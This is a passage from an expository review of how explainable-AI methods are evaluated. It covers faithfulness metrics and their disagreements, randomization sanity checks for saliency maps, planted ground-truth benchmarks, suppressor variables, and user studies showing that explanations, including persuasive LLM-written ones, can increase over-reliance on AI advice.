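Picard and colleagues therefore propose generating a replacement image for each network. They search for an image that reduces the signals entering the network's last layer to zero while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail found in natural photographs. This image removed more information than the other replacements for the same amount of strangeness. But Picard and colleagues did not show that using it makes rankings of attribution methods more accurate, and the search may not find the best image. Blücher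 and others had earlier combined the deletion and insertion tests into one measure to make rankings more consistent. When Picard and colleagues tried that measure with more methods and replacements, some of the inconsistency remained.

### Testing the measures themselves

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett and others tested the reliability of these measures with methods psychologists use to check questionnaires. If several questions measure anxiety, for instance, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Measures of faithfulness failed comparable checks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the attribution method that came first on one measure often came last on another, and some results depended strongly on settings whose effects the measures' inventors had not documented.

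Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, applied similar checks to explanations of a model's uncertainty. These explanations show which features make the model unsure, which might help a doctor decide what further information to collect. To produce them, the researchers randomly disabled parts of a network many times, explained each resulting prediction, and recorded how much each feature's score varied. They then tested the explanations by feature flipping, a kind of deletion test, replacing the highest-scoring features one by one and checking whether the uncertainty fell.

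They used two datasets, one with 11 chemical measurements for each wine and the other, MNIST, with images of handwritten digits. Two of their checks use Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Ranking consistency measures whether the explanation methods rank in the same order on different inputs. Inter-method reliability measures whether different methods do well and badly on the same inputs.

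| Check on feature flipping | Wine | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking consistency | 0.845 | 0.261 |
| Inter-method reliability | 0.821 | 0.036 |

The same measure was reliable on the wine data but unreliable on the digits. This may be partly because the networks were rarely unsure about the digits, so tiny changes in uncertainty could look large in relative terms. Replacing features can also create new uncertainty, because the altered input is unlike anything the network has seen. Schiller and colleagues describe their experiments as illustrations, since they cover only two datasets with 100 inputs in each of five test sets.

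They also point out that low inter-method reliability may be harmless, because different methods can succeed on different inputs. Low ranking consistency is a bigger problem for someone choosing a method, but averaging rankings over many inputs reduces it. Under the standard formula for combining test questions, a correlation of 0.261 between the rankings from single digits implies a correlation of about 0.97 between the average rankings from two sets of 100 digits. The measure could therefore be good enough for choosing a method for general use but nearly worthless for judging the explanation of one decision. Averaging cannot remove a bias that affects every input, such as one caused by replacing features with values that favour one kind of method.

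A reliable measure can still be not very informative. On the wine data, in one version of the experiment, the average correlation between feature rankings from different reruns was 0.005 for SHAP and 0.128 for LIME. Their explanations of uncertainty were therefore close to random orderings, which Schiller and colleagues expected because the technique is not valid for explainers that rely on random sampling. Yet on feature flipping, where lower scores are better, SHAP scored 1.219 and LIME 1.209, while the three other methods scored between 1.115 and 1.124. A user could not tell from these scores alone that SHAP's and LIME's rankings were barely reproducible.

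Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) provide a much broader comparison for tabular data in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble on 32 datasets, then explained predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the output. They divided the results into 20 groups by the models' accuracy and by whether every model was right or every model was wrong about the case.

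One of their two measures of faithfulness, the Faithfulness Estimate, changes features and calculates the correlation between their scores and the resulting changes in the output. The other, Selectivity, removes features in order of importance, like a deletion curve. These are the lowest and highest group averages:

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
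|---|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Feature Ablation does far better than the other two methods on the Faithfulness Estimate. All three are almost equal on Selectivity, with averages that differ by at most about 0.04 within a group. Pereira and colleagues suspect that Feature Ablation does well on the Faithfulness Estimate because the two follow similar logic. If both used the same replacement values and changed one feature at a time, the correlation that the Faithfulness Estimate measures would be perfect by construction.

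In the word example, Feature Ablation would give 0 to A, 0 to B and 0.4 to C. It would get a perfect correlation while missing that the model needs A or B. LIME's poor result may also be weak evidence about LIME in general. Pereira and colleagues used only 200 synthetic records for each explanation, with weights that fell very quickly with distance, and they suggest that such a narrow neighbourhood may have held too little information.

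The three methods may have nearly tied on Selectivity because they order features about equally well, or because the measure doesn't distinguish good orders from bad ones. Adding a random order to the comparison would help separate these explanations. If the random order scored about as well as SHAP, the measure would be useless on those datasets.

### An incomplete requirement or unreliable measures

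One response to this disagreement is to stop trusting the measures. A 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and others concluded that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Azzolin and others questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal at all for networks that analyse graphs.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega cite both conclusions and offer a different diagnosis. They argue that the general requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the model's behaviour is sound but incomplete, because someone has to decide what the explanation means before anyone can check whether it is accurate. "The reason is word A" could mean that A is enough for a high score or that the score depends on A. In the word example, the first claim is roughly true and the second is false. Sufficiency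 and comprehensiveness do not contradict each other, because they test different claims.

To make such choices visible, Shanklin and colleagues write measures of faithfulness in a common form:

faithfulness = 𝒜 over ω of ℓ(ω)

Each ω is a comparison between the original input and an altered one. The assessment ℓ states how far the model's two outputs support the explanation, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines the results into one number. They express eight existing measures this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of the eight show the range:

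| Measure | Altered inputs | What supports the explanation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the named words kept | The output stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The named words removed | The output falls | One comparison |
| Area over the deletion curve | Top feature removed, then the top two, and so on | The output falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Any changes the tester specifies | The output changes by the predicted amount | Average |
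| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with higher total scores cause larger changes | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and the area over the deletion curve differ only in which altered inputs they use. If the two disagree, a developer knows that the cause is the number of features removed or the way they were removed.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features and a highest score of 20, and compare three explanations. Each measure picks a different winner:

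| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Second | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| Third | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals do not depend on erratic behaviour. Every number is exact, so the reversals do not come from sampling noise either, and more data or computation would not remove the disagreement.

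On this account, evaluators must justify their choice of measure by the setting in which people will use the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues name three kinds of reasons: what the explanation is meant to explain, what the rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves. They apply these to the notices American lenders send to refused applicants. A developer has a different purpose when checking whether a model's diagnosis depends on a hospital watermark, which favours comprehensiveness. A doctor who will read only the highlighted part of a report needs to know whether that part is enough to support the prediction, which favours sufficiency.

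This argument persuasively explains disagreements between measures, but not why a single measure is reliable on wines and unreliable on digits when the claim and the scoring method stay the same. Shanklin and colleagues accept that measurement error exists but treat it as a separate problem. They argue only that a measure's reliability does not show that it measures the right thing. Miró-Nicolau and others could accept that point and still object to using a measure that gives erratic results.

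The effect of replacement values is harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether it is part of an explanation's claim or part of its error. The answer probably depends on the data. In lending, "compared with the average applicant" and "compared with an applicant who was just approved" are both meaningful comparisons, so the replacement is part of what the explanation claims. When a grey rectangle replaces a dog in a photograph, hardly anyone is interested in how the two compare. The rectangle is a rough way to estimate what the network would do without the dog, and if a blurred patch gives a different estimate, at least one of the estimates is poor. Picard and colleagues' results therefore look more like error than like a legitimate choice between claims.

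The framework also assumes part of its conclusion. All eight measures share a standard of accuracy because the framework admits only measures that test an explanation against a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It excludes ROAR because ROAR changes the model, and it would also exclude a test that examined a network's internal calculations. Someone who thinks faithfulness is about those calculations disagrees with the shared standard, not just an unfinished detail. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge the limited scope.

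Saying that the right measure depends on context is risky, because a company could try all eight and report the one on which its explanations score best. Choosing the claim, the replacement values and the measure before seeing any results would prevent this. The company could then repeat the test with a few other replacement values that suit the same claim, and include random explanations for comparison. If the result changed with the replacement values, or random explanations scored as well as the company's own, it would have no grounds for calling its explanations faithful. Passing would still not prove them correct, so researchers also test explainers on models whose correct explanations they know in advance.

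## Testing explanation methods against known answers

A neural network with random weights has learned nothing about the pictures it receives, so an explanation of its output should differ from an explanation of a trained network's output. A tester can check for this difference without knowing what either explanation should be. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and two popular methods failed it.

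### Scrambling a network layer by layer

The tester computes a saliency map for a picture using the trained network. She then replaces the weights in the top layer, which produces the output, with random numbers and computes the map again. Next she randomizes the layer below as well, and continues downwards until the whole network is random, recomputing the map after each layer. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. In a variant, she randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

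Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps with Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output for each pixel | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Regions where the last convolutional layer's signals favour the class | Map changed |
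| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through each ReLU | No change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | No change |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | Gradients multiplied by pixel values | Similar appearance, different signs |

In the last row, the shape of a bird was still visible after several steps. The large scores mostly stayed large, but their signs became random almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The shape stays visible because these methods multiply by the input image. The background of a handwritten digit is all zeros, so Gradient × Input gives it a score of zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out even if the network is random.

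In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new pictures, these networks did no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, which could make the networks' answers look well founded.

The methods that failed produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a network. A viewer who sees the outline of a dog may well assume it shows why the network labeled the image "dog".

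### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should depend on the model's weights but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One reason is that noise gets an excellent score. Consider a program that ignores the network and draws a fresh random map each time. Its maps before and after scrambling are unrelated, which looks like extreme sensitivity to the weights. A common measure of similarity between images, SSIM, contains the factor

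(2 × cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical patches and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so random maps score about as well as possible. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave partly like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make it affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after scrambling. Strong signals in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if one group of signals is ten times as strong as another of equal size, and the stronger group's total contribution under random weights is positive, the weaker group's contribution will exceed it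 at most about 3% of the time. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past the scrambled layer unchanged, so the output stays similar and the explanation should too.

Binder and colleagues compared the scrambling test with a removal-based measure on 1,000 photographs, replacing the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. On the removal-based measure, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the signals that produced it. Removal-based measures have biases of their own, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, so this result doesn't prove that the scrambling test ranked the methods wrongly. Their theoretical arguments are the better reason to use the scrambling test only to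 check whether an explanation changes at all.

Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and looked different from maps of a random network, so both methods passed. In an ordinary photograph of one object, a correct map and an outline of everything can look alike, which may be why Guided Backpropagation had seemed insensitive. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to scrambling.

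### Revised versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test with two new versions. Both scramble the model's weights either from the bottom layer up or all at once. One version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, so that random speckle is no longer mistaken for sensitivity. Gradient methods did worse on this version, as one would expect from Binder and colleagues' argument.

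The other version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates their entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of pixels in each bin. The result is the relative rise in H after the tester scrambles the whole network. If 90% of pixels are in one bin and 10% in another, H is 0.33. If scrambling makes the split even, H becomes 0.69, a rise of 113%. A program that draws random maps has about the same entropy each time, so its rise is close to zero.

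Random maps scored lower on the entropy version than on the original test, but they did not always come last. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below them. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was consistently best. All of them changed at least somewhat, so all passed the yes-or-no test.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the three tests on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test gives the same results after minor changes to the inputs or weights and different results after disruptive ones. Here are the scores across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods:

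| Test | Average reliability | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Averaged maps | 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| Entropy | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.74 |

The entropy version beat the original in 12 of the 16 combinations, though often by less than the variation between repeated runs. It assumes that an explanation of a random network should be more complex than one of a trained network, which is plausible for photographs but could fail for other data.

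Scrambling cannot show that an explanation is right. An explainer that reversed the sign of every score would still pass, because the reversal would affect the maps before and after scrambling equally. To catch that error, a tester needs to know the correct scores.

### Planting the answer

The simplest way to know the correct answer is to use a model that people can read. The district model ignores group membership, so a tester can mark any nonzero score for that feature as an error. SHAP passes this test when it fills in missing features independently of the known ones, but fails when it fills them in based on the known ones. Even for a readable model, the correct scores depend on which question the tester wants the explanation to answer.

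With a complicated network, a tester can instead control which parts of a picture predict its label. Suppose she labels photographs by tossing a coin, then adds a small coloured patch to every photograph labelled "heads". The rest of the picture is unrelated to the label, so a network that labels new photographs correctly more than half the time must be using the patch. If the patch covers 1% of the picture and the explainer gives it only 1% of the total score, the explainer has done no better than spreading its scores evenly.

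*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) generates entire images, each containing a tetromino, a shape made of four blocks as in the game Tetris, on a noisy background. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform that uses these images, describes the simplest version, in which one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, the shape covers 256 of the image's 4,096 pixels. An explainer that picked 256 pixels at random would find about 16 of the shape's pixels, or 6.25%, so a useful method has to score higher than that.

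*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 40,000 such images and adds a more realistic test with artificial lesions in MRI brain scans. The lesions have irregular, organic shapes and sit within real anatomy, but the tester still knows which pixels belong to them. Each method's settings are chosen on separate images before the final comparison, so that a poor choice doesn't decide the result.

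The planted answer shows where the information is, which may differ from what the network uses. A network could recognise the coloured patch from one corner and ignore the rest. A correct map would then highlight only that corner, but get a lower score for missing most of the patch. A network could also recognise an L image by the absence of a T, so a map that highlights the empty top-left corner might be right.

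Explanation methods do worse on these images when the background noise is smooth, meaning that neighbouring pixels have similar values. According to *EXACT*, they then tend to highlight background pixels as important. The network may be using those pixels, so highlighting them is not necessarily a mistake.

### Features that matter without predicting anything

The background just outside the T contains no information about the class. But if the noise there resembles the noise inside the T, a network can subtract one from the other to detect the shape more easily. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it suppresses noise in another feature.

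Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of patients aged 20, 40 and 60, and half of each age group is ill. A patient's blood pressure is 100, plus half her age, plus 20 if she is ill. The best model calculates

pressure − 0.5 × age − 100,

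which is 20 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one. Age alone is no better than guessing. Pressure alone identifies 83% of patients correctly, because a reading of 130 could come from an ill 20-year-old or a healthy 60-year-old. With both features, the model is always right.

SHAP with independent filling gives these scores:

| Patient | Pressure | Model output | Score for pressure | Score for age |
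|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, aged 20 | 130 | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| Healthy, aged 60 | 130 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Ill, aged 60 | 150 | 20 | +20 | −10 |

A doctor who read the second row would conclude that the patient is healthy because of her age, and might infer that the disease is rarer in older people, although it is equally common at every age. Conditional filling does not solve the problem, because it gives this patient −5 for each feature.

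In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that explanation methods give to two features in a model, one of which is unrelated to the outcome. Most of the methods they studied gave the unrelated feature a non-zero score. The best linear model gives this feature −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative one, where c is the correlation between their noise and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative and unrelated features. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the unrelated feature's weight is slightly larger in absolute value.

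Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind cannot reliably validate models, find confounders or suggest what to change. They would require, at a minimum, that any feature a method marks as important be statistically associated with the outcome, a condition that *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* proposed earlier. They add that measures based on removing features cannot detect the problem. Removing age from the clinic's model makes its predictions worse, so the high score for age appears faithful.

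Whether the score is wrong depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer who asks what the model does with its inputs needs an explanation that includes age, because the model subtracts half the patient's age. But age should not appear in the explanation given to a doctor who asks what distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones. Haufe and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a model may not "use" a protected attribute if it only removes variance related to it. A lender's model that adjusted for race in this way would still need each applicant's race as an input, which the law might forbid. Their argument against treating scores as evidence about the world is much stronger.

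It also applies to advice. Entering a higher age would lower the output of the clinic's model, but a real patient's blood pressure rises as she gets older, and the two effects cancel out. It applies to readable models too, because anyone can read the age coefficient of −0.5 and draw the same false conclusion about the disease.

A low score on the tetromino images with smooth noise may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly shows the network using the background to cancel noise. The second is impossible when the noise in each pixel is independent. Some methods ignore suppressors by taking correlations in the data into account, but Haufe and colleagues report that these methods either work only for linear models or perform worse on non-linear data.

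### Looking for a shortcut

Developers often use explanations to search for shortcuts, which are features that predict the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the word "portable" on Rudin's chest x-rays. The search is much easier if the developer already suspects a particular feature. She can then measure the feature's share of the explanation's total score and compare it with the share in a network trained on images without the shortcut. Guided Backpropagation may outline the word in both networks simply because letters have sharp edges, so without the second network she would wrongly think she had confirmed her suspicion.

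Yona and Greenfeld's test on pictures with two objects is an encouraging example of such a search, since the maps correctly showed which object each network relied on. But the researchers knew which object to look for. If she knows what to look for, she can also do without the map by covering the word and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

Without a suspect, the developer has to judge everything the explanation highlights. Suppose a model has 50 harmless features, and the explainer wrongly flags each of them 10% of the time. If she is checking one named feature, her risk of a false alarm is 10%. If she looks through all 50 and the errors are independent, her risk of at least one false alarm is

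1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%,

and she can expect five. Suppressors such as lighting and weather would add more, because the network uses them although they do not predict the class. She may also overlook the real shortcut. If one hospital's machine makes every x-ray slightly brighter, there is no particular spot for a saliency map to highlight. This fits the later finding by Adebayo and others that post-hoc methods may miss spurious correlations.

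Haufe and colleagues also mention a success, in which Lapuschkin and others used explanation methods while finding a watermark that acted as a shortcut. But Haufe and colleagues warn that such a find could be a coincidence, since a method may highlight a feature that happens to be a confounder without being able to pick out confounders in general. A count of successes is also little help in estimating how many shortcuts went unnoticed.

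### From planted cases to real models

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, doubts that anyone can evaluate explanations of real models. People use machine learning to find patterns that they cannot put into words, so they have nothing to check an explanation against. He compares this to judging a translation from German without knowing German.

Testing an explanation method on a planted feature, such as a coloured patch that the model is known to rely on, is better at exposing a poor method than at confirming a good one. A method that misses the patch will probably miss subtler features too. Finding the patch is weaker evidence of reliability, because the test may be easier than the method's intended use, and the method may still fail on a model that combines dozens of correlated inputs.

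A lender can narrow this gap by planting a known answer in its own data. It could copy its loan records, change the recorded outcomes so that everyone who applied on a Tuesday defaulted, and train the same type of model on the copy. The correlations between income, debt and postcode would stay the same, so the test would be closer to real use than one with tetrominoes. Before testing an explanation method on the new model, the lender would have to check that the model's predictions depend on the day.

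The same exercise can measure how well an analyst finds shortcuts without being told what to look for. A colleague would choose the planted feature, keep it secret and give the analyst explanations from several altered models mixed with several unaltered ones. The lender could then judge how far to rely on such a search from how often the analyst finds the planted shortcut and how often they wrongly report one in an unaltered model.

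## Testing whether explanations help the people who use them

Asking an analyst to find a shortcut hidden in a model tests both the analyst and the explanation method. This is closer to ordinary use than testing the method alone, because a loan officer, doctor or refused applicant has to read an explanation, understand it and act on it. People can fail at any of these steps even when the explanation is perfectly faithful. Researchers measure the effect on people in several ways, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

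### Five things to measure

The simplest tests are to ask people which explanation they prefer or, usually with a questionnaire, how much they trust the system. Neither shows whether people understood the explanation, so some researchers give them new cases and ask them to predict the model's output. Researchers can also check whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it, or whether someone refused by a model can use the explanation to find grounds to contest the refusal.

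The lender in the earlier example tells rejected applicants that they have "insufficient employment stability", although its model ignores employment. Applicants may well prefer this explanation to a list of SHAP scores and trust the lender for its clarity. But if asked whether the model would approve the same person after two more years in the job, they would probably say yes and be wrong. If the real cause was a typing error in the debt record, a loan officer would see no reason in the explanation to overrule the model, and the applicant would check the wrong part of her file.

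Real explanations can also improve one outcome while leaving another unchanged. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Martens and others used a language model to turn SHAP scores and counterfactuals into short stories. Members of the public found the stories more convincing than the originals in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. The SHAP stories also greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but had no effect on whether they agreed with its decisions.

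*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, recommends measuring both how well people understand a system and how well they think they do. People who overestimate their understanding may use the system too much. The report also distinguishes trust from reliance, which means acting on the system's advice. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but people can rely on a system they distrust, for example because they have no time to do the work themselves.

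Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that explanations should suit the goals of the people who read them. How to measure whether an explanation helps also depends on those goals. A test of decision accuracy is suitable for a doctor, but it reveals little about whether an explanation helps an applicant, whose only decision may be whether to object.

### How often researchers test with people

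*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% used a quantitative measure and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of those user studies, or about 16 of the 312 papers, involved experts in the field where the method would be used. Quantitative testing became slightly more common over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed around 20%.

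Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, arrived at a far lower figure. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found, 253 used terms that suggested testing with people. They discarded 16 as off topic, read the other 237, and found that 128 had tested their method on people. That is 54% of the papers they read and 0.7% of all those they found.

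The 0.7% is probably much too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and its phrases included "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%, but Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers themselves, found 22%. The samples also differ, since many of the 18,254 papers may apply an existing method instead of proposing a new one. Nauta and colleagues' figure is the better estimate for new methods at leading conferences, though it only covers papers up to 2020.

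The 54% is more troubling because it concerns papers whose summaries mention human testing or feedback. Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many tests did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

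Some researchers object to user studies on principle. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that reflect the model more closely. This is a good objection to asking people which explanations they prefer. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital watermark, a map that faithfully shows this will look absurd and may get a low rating. But the map could help a doctor reject the diagnosis, and a test of her decisions would measure that benefit.

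### Clinicians and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2023, Jabbour and others published a randomised study of whether clinicians' review of explanations protects patients from a biased model.

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their test results and chest x-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% on two cases they assessed without AI.

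They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The clinicians were randomly assigned to two groups: 226 also saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were saliency maps, shown as heatmaps over the x-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

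Adding the changes that Jabbour and others reported to the baseline gives these accuracies:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The biased model did serious harm, and the heatmaps did not reliably reduce it. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse, but the interval excludes a full recovery of the 11.3 points lost. Even with the standard model, the extra 1.5 points could easily be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap heavily.

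This failure occurred even though the heatmaps showed signs of the model's bias. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap shows before they can use it. They may also have dismissed highlighted bones as noise, which would be understandable given how unstable saliency maps can be. The study used written cases with no patient at risk, and each clinician saw only three biased predictions. Clinicians who worked with the same model for months might learn to recognise its bias, or they might stop looking at the heatmaps.

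### Why a good argument can make things worse

Following advice that is wrong is called over-reliance, and average accuracy can hide it. For a choice between two answers, let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let r be how often people follow its advice when it is right, and w how often they follow it when it is wrong. Then

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose an explanation makes people follow the AI more often, raising the rate at which they accept its correct answers (r) from 80% to 90% and its wrong answers (w) from 50% to 60%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, their accuracy rises from 72.5% to 77.5%, and the explanation looks helpful. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, their accuracy falls from 62% to 60%. In both cases, the share of the AI's mistakes they catch falls from 50% to 40%.

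An experiment in which explanations did help seems to fit this pattern. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Participants who also saw a written explanation made more accurate decisions, but the explanations made them follow the advice more often whether or not it was correct. Because the system was right 75% of the time, following its advice more often was enough to improve their accuracy.

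The same experiment shows that people can be swayed by a cue that carries no information. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether these assessments agreed or not. Participants still followed the advice more often when they could see that the two agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

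Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. A quarter of participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), but their reliance on the predictions did (p = 0.03). The explanations increased reliance whether the prediction was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

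The flat accuracy is unsurprising given the formula. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if people followed both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only two points. With 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference that small.

Earlier studies had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

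Plausible explanations probably encourage over-reliance because they are as easy to write for a wrong answer as for a right one. An explanation helps readers catch errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong and they know what the difference means. GPT-4o's explanations may not have looked different when its answers were wrong. The biased model's heatmaps did look different, but readers didn't know what the difference meant. Marusich and colleagues also cite work by Danry and others in which deliberately deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones.

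### Designs that reduced over-reliance

"Cognitive forcing" makes people think before they accept an AI system's advice by adding work, such as recording their own answer first. Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and others in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made predictions of diabetes more accurate. Together, these two improvements are better evidence of help than a rise in accuracy alone, though the benefit may have come more from the reflection than from the explanations.

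Another approach is to show how uncertain the model is. In an earlier study by Marusich and others, people made better decisions with this information than with the prediction alone. Unlike a fluent argument, the stated uncertainty can vary from case to case. Showing it only helps if the model is wrong more often when its stated uncertainty is higher.

People also rely on advice more sensibly when they can check it, according to research cited by Mishra and colleagues. This may be why saliency maps helped radiologists in the lung lesion study mentioned earlier. A loan officer can check a debt figure against a bank statement, but she can't check a SHAP score of +9. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers specifically.

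Making people more suspicious of the AI is not enough. Mishra and colleagues describe a study in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on it less, whether or not the AI was correct. Such a design lowers w in the formula, but it also lowers r, so the overall result is worse when the AI is mostly accurate. For their own system, Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when these conflict, and telling users what a conflict implies about the system's reliability. They have not yet tested either idea.

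Extra thinking also takes time that some users don't have. Wabro argues in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* that doctors in an emergency often can't examine an explanation closely enough to find its errors. A well-designed black box, he argues, might therefore sometimes be ethically better than a poorly designed explainable system. He draws on interviews with software engineers in cardiology and did not measure harm to patients. Still, his argument suggests that a test should give doctors no more time than they would have at work.

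### Study designs that others can reuse

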